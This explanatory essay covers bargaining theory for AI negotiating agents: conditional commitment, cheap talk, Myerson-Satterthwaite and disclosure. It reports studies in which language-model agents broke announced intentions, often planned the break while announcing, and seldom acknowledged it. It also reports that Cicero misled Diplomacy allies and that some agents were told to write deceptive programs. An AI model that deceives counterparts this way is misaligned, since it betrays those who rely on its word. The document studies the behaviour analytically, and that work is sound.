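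The buyer and the supplier can each do this against any known offer and secure 3.90. But the game never yields more than 6 in total, so they can't both get 3.90, and no fixed pair of offers is an equilibrium. If the reward for cheating a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the same strategy would earn only 2.90 and wouldn't be worthwhile. Side payments therefore work in some dilemmas and fail in others, because a player can use them to buy the other side's cooperation while remaining free to cheat.

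### Agents that learn to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether software can learn to use conditional commitments. In the paper's game, each agent proposes its own action, then all the agents see the proposals and vote on the joint plan. If everyone accepts, the game enforces the plan. If anyone refuses, each agent acts freely. This avoids the circularity because an agent's commitment depends on the others' votes for a visible plan, so the agents don't need to read each other's code.

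The agents were small neural networks. To maximise its own payoff, each learned by trial and error what to propose, when to accept, and how to act without an agreement. The training method, differentiable commitment learning, also lets an agent calculate how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept. The agent uses the other agents' networks for this or, in a decentralised version, its own estimates of them. An optional penalty applies to proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement.

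Zhu and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives over ten runs each. In the first, the agents learned independently with a standard algorithm. In the second, they could offer each other payments. In the third, a mediator recommended actions and was trained to maximise the total payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this test gave each agent −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other agent got −3.

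The agents trained with the new method learned to cooperate and earned a joint payoff of −2, the best possible. The independent learners and those with payments ended in mutual defection, with a joint payoff of −4. The unconstrained mediator came second, while a constrained version settled on neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. When the agents trained with the new method had no agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero.

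In another game, one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no agreement about a single round could benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each a net gain of 1 every two rounds.

A test with larger groups used a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pool grow by half and the group shares the total. Each agent would rather let the others contribute. The last column below shows the joint payoff if every agent contributed one unit.

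| Agents | Plans accepted | Joint payoff | If all contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. Agents in larger groups did keep reaching agreement, but they left a growing share of the possible gains unclaimed. The result for five agents is almost exactly what four contributors and one free rider would produce. If the group shares the pool equally, each contributor gains 0.20 and the free rider gains 1.20. The contributors still do better than with no agreement, so they have reason to accept the plan.

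### Language models that read each other's code

These small networks didn't use language, and the game enforced their promises. A language model that relies on a counterpart's code has to understand it first. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this with 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40.2% of the time when it answered directly and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

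Even a reader that makes mistakes can sustain cooperation. Suppose both sides cooperate whenever they judge the other's program to be cooperative, and their judgments are wrong 12% of the time. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, two cooperative programs average about 2.87 each. A program that always cheats would fool its counterpart 12% of the time and average 1.48. It would have to fool it more than 47% of the time to do better by cheating. The benchmark doesn't show how hard this would be, because nobody wrote its programs to mislead a language model.

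The same study had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the code its opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and agents of every type generally did best when paired with a cooperative one.

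The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types multiply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could become stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

These results are weaker evidence about conditional commitment than one might expect from the set-up. The agents could rewrite their programs after every stage, so no program bound its owner for long. The programs also relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and can sustain cooperation in repeated play without either agent seeing the other's code.

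In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to revise one agent's program repeatedly in response to the other's, using payoffs and software tests as feedback. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing. But its judgment, unlike a proof, can be wrong, and an agent that mistakes a defector for a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets nothing.

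## Announcing intentions without being bound

Most of what negotiators say about their plans isn't binding. A buyer's agent may write "we will move to your ordering platform in March" without a signed mandate, deposit or readable program to back it, and can then do something else without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that such talk doesn't change anyone's payoff directly, but people act on what they hear, and a listener who acts on a falsehood may do something that hurts the speaker too. They disagreed both with economists who asked why anyone would tell the truth when lying carries no direct penalty and with those who assumed that communication leads players to an efficient equilibrium.

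### When to believe a stated plan

Farrell and Rabin judge a statement of intent by two properties. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it, which gives the speaker a reason to keep its word. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, which makes it informative, because a speaker with other plans would not have made it.

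An announcement has both properties when the parties only need to coordinate. Suppose a buyer and a supplier can each file an order on platform A or platform B, and each gains 1 if they pick the same one. If the buyer announces A and the supplier believes it, the supplier files on A, so the buyer wants to file there too. A buyer that planned to use B would have no reason to announce A, since the two would then file on different platforms.

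The stag hunt is harder. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares alone. Here, a buyer and a supplier can each redesign their systems to fit the other's, with payoffs like those the game theorist Robert Aumann used in 1990:

| | Supplier adapts | Supplier stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer adapts | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Buyer stays put | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both parties to adapt, and also for both to stay put. Adapting is risky because a party can expect to gain from it only if it is at least seven-eighths sure the other will adapt too.

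The announcement "We will adapt" is self-committing because, if the supplier believes it and adapts, the buyer gets 9 by adapting too and only 8 by staying put. Aumann objected that the supplier learns nothing from the announcement. A buyer that intends to stay put would make the same announcement, since it gets 8 if the supplier adapts and 7 if the supplier doesn't, so the announcement is not self-signalling.

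However, a buyer that expects to be believed has no reason to stay put, because doing so would lower its payoff by 1. Aumann's objection matters most when the buyer doubts that its message will have any effect. It may then send the message in the hope that the supplier adapts, but stay put anyway. If staying put beside an adapting partner yielded 6 instead of 8, a buyer that meant to stay put would not want the supplier to adapt, and the announcement would have both properties.

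In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a supplier has no good reason to believe a buyer's promise to cooperate. If the supplier does believe it, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and only 3 by cooperating, using the payoffs from earlier. The buyer also wants the promise to be believed whether or not it plans to keep it. The supplier could safely believe an announcement that the buyer will cheat, but the buyer gains nothing by making one.

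Even an announcement with both properties has no effect if the recipient ignores it. If the supplier ignores all messages, the buyer has no reason to write meaningful ones, and if the messages are meaningless, the supplier is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin considered it absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie. People start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

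### Talk when interests partly conflict

A limited conflict of interest makes talk vaguer but still useful. Suppose a buyer knows how much it will order next month, while the supplier knows only that any amount from 0 to 100 units is equally likely. The supplier wants to stock exactly what the buyer will order, but the buyer wants 10 spare units on the shelf. An exact forecast isn't credible because the buyer would add 10, the supplier would learn to subtract 10, and the buyer would then add 20.

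The buyer can still convey some information with two rough messages. If it announces "a small order" when it needs fewer than 30 units and "a large order" when it needs more, the supplier stocks 15 or 65. A buyer that needs 20 would like a stock of 30, so it tells the truth because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out equilibria of this kind in 1982. The more spare stock the buyer wants, the less it can convey, and if it wants 25 or more spare units, the supplier can learn nothing from its messages.

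Talk also has limits when both sides want an agreement but disagree about which one. Suppose a buyer and a supplier each have a standard contract, and they can do business only if they choose the same one. The buyer's contract gives the buyer 3 and the supplier 1, while the supplier's contract gives the buyer 1 and the supplier 3. Without talk, in the symmetric equilibrium, each insists on its own contract three-quarters of the time, and they agree in only 37.5% of cases.

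Suppose instead that each agent announces a choice first. If the announcements match, both agents follow them, and otherwise they choose as before. Each agent announces its own contract 90% of the time, and the rate of agreement rises to about 49%. More rounds of announcements never raise it to half. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk in such games produces only partial coordination if there is even a small conflict. He noted that the analysis also applies to bargaining in which both sides know all the payoffs.

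When negotiators don't know each other's limits, talk can affect whether serious bargaining happens. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, analysed a negotiation that opens with non-binding messages. A party that sounds eager weakens its bargaining position, but if it sounds indifferent, the other side may not bother to continue.

In a simple example, a camera seller will accept no less than 60 dollars, and some buyers will pay up to 100 while others will pay up to 70. Buyers who say they are keen always get a reply and pay 80. The seller has time to answer only half of those who say they are mildly interested, and charges them 65. A buyer with a limit of 100 gains 20 by saying it is keen. Claiming mild interest would gain it 35 half the time, or 17.50 on average, so it tells the truth. A buyer with a limit of 70 can't pay 80, so it tells the truth too. Half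 of these buyers get a camera, whereas none would if the seller charged everyone 80. But if the seller answered more than four-sevenths of the mildly interested messages, buyers with a limit of 100 would gain more by pretending to be mildly interested.

A similar trade-off shows up in real sales. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of 100 dollars drew offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Sellers who would rather wait for a better price have reason to avoid round numbers.

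### Nine models and their assigned announcements

Software agents had to handle non-binding agreements before today's language-model agents existed. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then write their moves in secret, so they can break any agreement. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind found that agents able to agree on joint moves outperformed agents that couldn't. Agents that broke their agreements exploited the honest ones, but gained less when honest agents retaliated. That year, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, scored more than twice the average of the people it played online. Meta designed Cicero to send messages that matched its current plan, but Cicero could change the plan afterward, and critics later documented cases in which it misled its allies.

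Those systems played only Diplomacy. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six standard games for three to five players. In some games the models chose between two actions, such as ordering a cheap or an expensive dish when the table splits the bill. In others they picked a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake. The prompt gave the rules, instructed the model to maximise its own payout, listed every player's announcement, and then asked for the model's actual choice. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the study used its most frequent answer.

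On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. It hardly changed with group size.

Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that everyone else does what they announced. They then measured how often the models made each kind of deviation when the game offered an opportunity for it:

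| Deviation | Agent's own payoff | Group's result | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not worsen | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worsens | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Improves | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not improve | 19.3% |

In the fishing game, breaking an announcement can be harmless or even helpful. Three agents each take up to five fish, but if they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose one agent announces 2 fish and the other two announce 4 each. If they all keep to this, they take 10 and the lake collapses. If the first agent takes only 1 while the others keep to their announcements, it saves the lake and gets 1 fish instead of none.

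These categories depend on how Shi and colleagues measured the group's result. In the fishing game, they looked only at whether the lake survived, so an agent that took three more fish than it had announced counted as doing the group no harm if it didn't cause a collapse.

### What makes it a promise

Shi and colleagues assigned the models every combination of these announcements that differed in substance, so that every model faced the same opportunities. This makes the models easy to compare, but it changes what the 56.6% means, because the models did not choose the announcements themselves.

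In the public goods game, an agent gets back less than one token for each token it contributes. An agent that ignored all announcements and always contributed nothing would therefore "break" five of the six announcements it could receive, or 83%. In the dinner game, an agent that always ordered the expensive dish would deviate half the time. GPT-5-mini deviated at these same rates, 83% and 50%, for every group size. These figures largely reflect how often the experimenters assigned an announcement that a payoff maximiser would not follow.

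Normally, someone chooses to make a promise and someone else relies on it. Here, the announcement was assigned to the model, and no one relied on it because the other players were only numbers in the prompt. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to deviate from assigned announcements would probably also deviate from their own. That is plausible, but a model that writes its own announcement can also announce what it intends to do.

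Shi and colleagues also examined whether models noticed that they were deviating. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations and scored each from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it, such as noting that others can't see the final choice). About 54% of deviations scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model didn't acknowledge any change of course. Another 30% came with neutral phrases such as "reconsidering", and 16% with explicit or strategic awareness. The share scoring 1 or 2 was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 21% for Qwen3-235B, and it exceeded half for only four of the nine models. These scores support a weaker claim than the one Shi and colleagues make, which is that most of the models broke their announcements without stating any awareness of it.

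If a model's explanation doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't consider it, especially since the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and some developers filter the reasoning they release. In one explanation, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching any fish "would violate my promise", but its recorded action was to catch five, which looks more like confusion than deceit.

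### When models write their own announcements

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and finally chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw everyone's choices and payoffs, and rated how much they trusted each of the others. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 conditions, 18 with a single model and 108 with a mix of two, and ran each condition 20 times.

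The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in single-model groups. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks in which the announcement had already differed from the private plan.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| Going to a crowded bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
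| Volunteering for the group | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Paying into a common pool | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Joint project, lowest effort counts | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

The rates run from 0% to 98.6%. The paper attributes this whole range to a single model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's rate still varied widely, with Llama's ranging from 10.1% to 98.6%. A counterpart would therefore learn little from a model's overall honesty score about how it will behave in a particular negotiation.

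Across all 18 groups, the agents broke just under half of their announcements, and about four-fifths of the breaks were already in their written plans. The timing matters if an announcement counts as a promise, because a negotiator who gives its word while planning to break it may face legal liability that one who later changes its mind does not. In the volunteering game, however, GPT usually announced what it planned and then changed course after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. Their prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

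The two studies' findings on awareness are hard to compare directly because the models had different tasks. In the April study, they had to explain a choice after receiving an announcement, and often didn't mention the announcement. In the July study, they had to write about both the announcement and the choice before speaking.

### Broken announcements with good and bad results

The Diner's Dilemma shows why the rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of joint welfare. Five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish costs 2 dollars and is worth 5 to whoever eats it, while the expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 1.20 to every diner's share of the bill, including its own. So each diner gains by ordering it, but each ends up with 2 if all five do, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

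GPT and Llama agents both broke their announcements almost every time. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99. A listener could still have predicted what a Llama agent would order by assuming the opposite of what it announced. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar equilibrium, in which "my ability is low" means that the speaker's ability is high. The Llama agents nevertheless rated each other's trustworthiness at about 1.1 out of 5.

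Honest announcements did not guarantee a good result either. In the first round of the restaurant game, every Claude agent broke its announcement. In the second round only 6% did, and the rate stayed below 30% afterwards. But the agents had mostly started announcing the expensive dish they kept ordering, so they still earned 2.00. In the joint project, by contrast, Claude never broke an announcement and earned the maximum of 5 in every round.

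In the common pool, GPT and Claude both became more honest but ended with different payoffs. GPT broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude went from 100% to 8%. GPT's average payoff ended at 5.03, barely above the 5 that agents get if nobody contributes. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with the 7.50 that agents get if everyone contributes everything.

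### Mixed groups at the same table

Shi and colleagues also seated one agent with four that ran on a different model. These are the average payoffs in the restaurant game when the lone agent spoke first:

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
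| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama did worse than the other agents in each of these pairings. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Speaking last, with everyone else's announcements in view, lowered the lone Llama's payoff to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models interpreting announcements differently. In their account, Llama treats announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk and order the expensive dish regardless.

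The payoffs show who ordered what, because all five diners pay the same share of the bill and their payoffs differ only by the extra 5 that the expensive dish is worth. When the lone Llama agent spoke first, the payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time, while Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents.

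The reason Llama did so is less clear. In the all-Llama groups, the agents kept ordering cheaply although nearly every announcement they heard was for the expensive dish. Agents that took announcements as binding would have had little reason to do that. The study also measured how often one agent's action matched another's announcement, and the results only partly support the idea that Llama took announcements as binding. With one Llama among four Claude agents, the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time, while Llama's matched theirs only 55% of the time. Llama may just be more willing to order cheaply, whatever the other agents announce.

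In one case, with two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the result was reversed and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more on average. The payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered cheaply about nine times in ten, but they almost never did so when there was only one Llama agent. Shi and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and it weakens any general claim that Llama loses to GPT.

A large gap in earnings can also arise without one side exploiting the other. In the bar game, an agent that goes out earns 10 if fewer than half the group goes, and one that stays home earns nothing. A lone Claude among four Llama agents earned up to 8.51 more than they did, because they usually stayed home. But Llama agents also earned almost nothing in groups of their own, so they lost little by playing with Claude.

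### How people treat their word

Farrell and Rabin write that people appear to be more honest and less suspicious than game theory predicts. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk captured more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers with private information. Such bargainers would lie about their reservation prices whenever it benefited them. Farrell and Rabin took the result as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

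Promises about future actions can have a similar effect. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) that people playing a one-off trust game cooperated more when they could send a free message beforehand, and that promises were particularly effective.

The contrast with language models is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues did not run the games with people in either study. They told the models in both studies to maximise their own payout, so a model that drops an unprofitable announcement is following that instruction. A principal that cares about its reputation might instruct its agent differently. Shi and colleagues left for future work whether the mismatches would persist if the agents were told explicitly what an announcement means.

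## Revealing private information: the theory

When both sides hide their reservation prices, they sometimes miss sales that would have benefited both. Revealing a reservation price can save the sale, but the side that reveals it may get none of the gain.

### What hidden limits cost

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can prevent all such losses. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible item, each of whom knows their own limit but not the other's. The two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a worthwhile sale exists. Both parties care only about their average gain, either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no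 procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including a long exchange of messages between AI agents. For any procedure, a mediator could ask each party for its limit in confidence and then do for them what they would have done in equilibrium. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by bargaining differently, which is impossible in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to prove the theorem for mediators who give both sides a reason to be honest.

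Such a mediator can make honesty worthwhile by giving each party the whole gain from a sale. If the seller's limit is 50 dollars and the buyer's is 80, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 80. Neither can improve its own price by lying, because that price depends on the other's report. But the mediator is 30 dollars short. It could charge entry fees, but a buyer with a low limit or a seller with a high one expects little from the negotiation and won't pay much to join. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) prove the theorem in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* by showing that the fees can never cover the shortfall.

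Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed sealed offers between a buyer and a seller with hidden limits. As in the camera example, they trade at the midpoint of their offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, a seller with limit *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with limit *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4.

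If one unit is 100 dollars, a seller with a limit of 50 asks for 58.33. A buyer with a limit of 80 offers 61.67, and they trade at 60. But a buyer with a limit of 70 offers only 55, and they miss a gain of 20. A sale would be worthwhile in half of all pairings, yet they trade in only 28%. They still realise about 84% of the possible gain, because they miss only the sales worth less than 25 dollars. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better with these limits. To achieve every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy averaging 16.67 dollars per pair, equal to the entire gain from those sales.

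Even the 84% depends on the parties being committed to walking away from gains that they know exist, as Ausubel and colleagues point out. After the offers of 55 and 58.33, each side can work out the other's limit and see that both would gain from a sale at 60. If they could then resume bargaining, they would have had reason to make different offers to begin with. A program that ends the negotiation after one round could provide this commitment, if its owner can't restart it.

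The loss can be larger when the limits follow other patterns. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always realises at least half of the possible gain and that no higher guarantee is possible. The best guarantee proved earlier was only about 32%. The best procedure can be complicated and may depend heavily on knowing the exact odds of each limit, so real haggling can do worse.

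The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. If both sides know that the seller's limit is at most 60 and the buyer's at least 70, they can always trade at 65. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, although neither side knows beforehand whether a worthwhile sale is possible. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that fully efficient trade is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough. The loss also shrinks quickly in larger markets. In one model that Ausubel and colleagues describe, doubling the number of buyers and sellers cuts the loss to roughly a quarter.

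### What openness costs the buyer

Suppose a seller with a limit of 50 dollars names a single price for a bicycle, which the buyer can accept or refuse. The buyer's limit is 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100, each equally likely. The seller gains 10 on average by charging 60, 16 by charging 70, 18 by charging 80, 16 by charging 90 and 10 by charging 100, so it charges 80. Buyers with limits of 90 and 100 gain 10 and 20, so the average gain across all five possible buyers is 6. The joint surplus averages 24 instead of the possible 30, because buyers with limits of 60 and 70 don't buy.

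If every buyer proves its exact limit, the seller charges each one that amount. Every buyer gets a bicycle, but the seller takes the whole gain of 30.

Coarse disclosure works better for the buyer. Suppose buyers with limits of 60 and 70 can prove that their limit is "at most 70" and reveal nothing more. The seller then gains an average of 10 per buyer in this group whether it charges 60 or 70. If it charges 60, all of them buy, and those with a limit of 70 gain 10. The seller still charges everyone else 80.

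| What buyers reveal | Seller's average gain | Buyers' average gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Exact limit, all buyers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| "At most 70", where true | 22 | 8 | 30 |

The result for buyers depends on how the seller breaks its tie between 60 and 70. If it charges 70, its average is still 22, but the buyers' average drops back to 6. A seller with a limit of 49 would prefer 60. The claim "at most 70" also needs proof, since buyers at 80, 90 and 100 would like to make it too.

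*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies the same problem for consumers who choose what to prove about themselves. It finds that if consumers can only reveal everything or nothing, having that choice never benefits a consumer facing a monopolist. Anyone who reveals an exact limit pays that amount, so all consumers whose limits exceed the price for silent customers stay silent, and the seller has no reason to lower that price. For example, the bicycle buyers at 60 and 70 could reveal their exact limits while the others stayed silent. They would get bicycles but gain nothing, so the buyers' average would stay at 6, while the seller's would rise to 24.

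Consumers can do better if they can prove that their limit lies in a range. Suppose limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars and the product costs nothing to make. Without disclosure, the seller charges 50 and earns 25 on average, and consumers gain 12.50. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues describe, consumers above 50 prove that they are between 50 and 100, those from 25 to 50 prove that range, and so on, halving each time. The seller does best by charging each group the bottom of its range. It then earns 33.33 on average, consumers gain 16.67, and nobody faces a higher price than without disclosure.

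Ali and colleagues proved that, whatever the distribution of limits, some grouping of this kind benefits consumers without making any of them worse off. But there are other equilibria, including one in which everybody reveals everything and the seller takes all the gains from trade. Consumers may therefore need an intermediary to coordinate what they reveal. The intermediary could also certify, for example, that someone's income lies in a certain range without passing on the exact figure.

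When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help the consumer. A consumer who strongly prefers one brand can reveal this to the rival brand and hide it from the favourite. The rival must then cut its price to have any chance of a sale, and the favourite must compete with that lower price. In an example from Ali and colleagues, both sellers charge 2 without disclosure. With disclosure, the rival offers its product at cost, which is zero, and the consumer buys from the favourite for 1.

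What an agent gains or loses by disclosing its limit also depends on who sets the price. If the bicycle seller and the buyer split the gain evenly once they knew each other's limits, full disclosure would give each an average of 15. The buyer would do much better than if it kept its limit secret, and the seller would do worse.

### When silence gives the limit away

If buyers can prove their limits, a seller can draw conclusions about a buyer who doesn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this can force everyone to disclose, a process known as unravelling.

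Suppose the bicycle's price is always midway between the seller's limit of 50 and the average limit the seller expects the buyer to have. If all buyers stay silent, that average is 80 and the price is 65. A buyer with a limit of 60 can't pay that, but would pay only 55 after proving its limit. A buyer at 70 would pay 60, so both disclose. The seller now expects silent buyers to have limits of 80, 90 or 100, and charges them 70. A buyer at 80 therefore discloses to pay 65 instead. That leaves buyers at 90 and 100, who pay 72.50. The buyer at 90 would rather disclose and pay 70, after which the seller knows that anyone still silent has a limit of 100.

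Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If proof costs 3 dollars, the buyer at 90 would pay 73 in total by disclosing, so it stays silent along with the buyer at 100. Unravelling also stops early if some buyers have no proof. Suppose half the buyers at each limit have none. The seller can't tell them from buyers who are withholding proof, so it charges all silent buyers about 67, which buyers at 90 and 100 are happy to pay. A buyer at 60 who has no proof loses the sale. Silence will therefore reveal more as more AI agents become able to prove facts about their principals, even for a principal who would prefer that no agent had this ability.

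The process also stops if a naive seller infers nothing from silence and keeps charging 65. When the seller names a single price, buyers may have no reason to separate themselves from their group. For example, a monopolist that charges 80 to a group with limits of 80, 90 and 100 would also charge 80 to a buyer who proved a limit of exactly 80. This is why the groupings that Ali and colleagues propose can survive.

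### Limits and priorities

A supply contract may cover delivery, warranty and payment dates as well as price. A party can reveal which of these matters most to it without revealing the worst deal it would accept.

Suppose a buyer gains 30 from fast delivery and 10 from a long warranty, while a supplier gains 10 from slow delivery and 30 from a short warranty. If they don't know each other's priorities and meet halfway on both issues, each gains 20. If they tell each other their priorities, they can agree on fast delivery and a short warranty, which gives each of them 30 and raises the joint surplus from 40 to 60.

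Learning the other side's limit would not have shown the buyer or the supplier this trade. The supplier would have learned how far it could push the buyer before the buyer walked away. A ranking such as "delivery matters more to me than warranty" reveals much less about the buyer's limit.

Revealing priorities still carries some risk. If the supplier reveals that it cares most about the warranty, the buyer can pretend to care most about it too. The buyer can then ask for fast delivery and a discount of 9 in return for giving up the long warranty. This deal gives the buyer a gain of 39 and the supplier a gain of 21. Because 21 is slightly more than the supplier would get by meeting halfway, it may accept without noticing the bluff. An agent can reduce this risk by asking for the other side's ranking of priorities at the same time as it reveals its own.

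Bargaining over many issues together can also reduce the damage from secrecy, because surprises on individual items partly cancel out. Two firms may be fairly sure that a whole contract is worthwhile, even if neither knows how much the other values each clause. But the theory becomes more complicated. When Figueroa and Skreta (2026) extend the single-item model to two assets in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, each party's private information already has three dimensions.

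### Disclosing only to an agent that is bound

A buyer's agent might willingly reveal its limit if the seller's agent had to do the same and could not use the information to raise the price. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds this possibility to the theory of conditional commitments. Each agent submits a device that determines whether it discloses its private information and how it acts, and both can depend on the other agent's device. An agent can disclose everything it privately knows or nothing, and what it discloses must be true. Both agents start with the same beliefs about what each might privately know, and they can base their actions on a shared random draw.

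In the bicycle sale, each device could reveal its owner's limit only if the other device is identical, then trade at the midpoint of the two limits whenever the buyer's is higher. It would reveal nothing to any other device and refuse to trade with it. The seller with a limit of 50 and the buyer with a limit of 70, who missed a sale with sealed offers, would now trade at 60. Neither can gain by submitting a different device, because the other party's device would then refuse to trade.

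This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which allows parties to lie about their limits. Here they can't lie, and an agent that conceals its limit loses the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that conditional disclosure can sustain every outcome that the players can jointly produce, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. This includes every efficient outcome. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for commitments without disclosure, excluded any outcome that gave a player a reason to lie.

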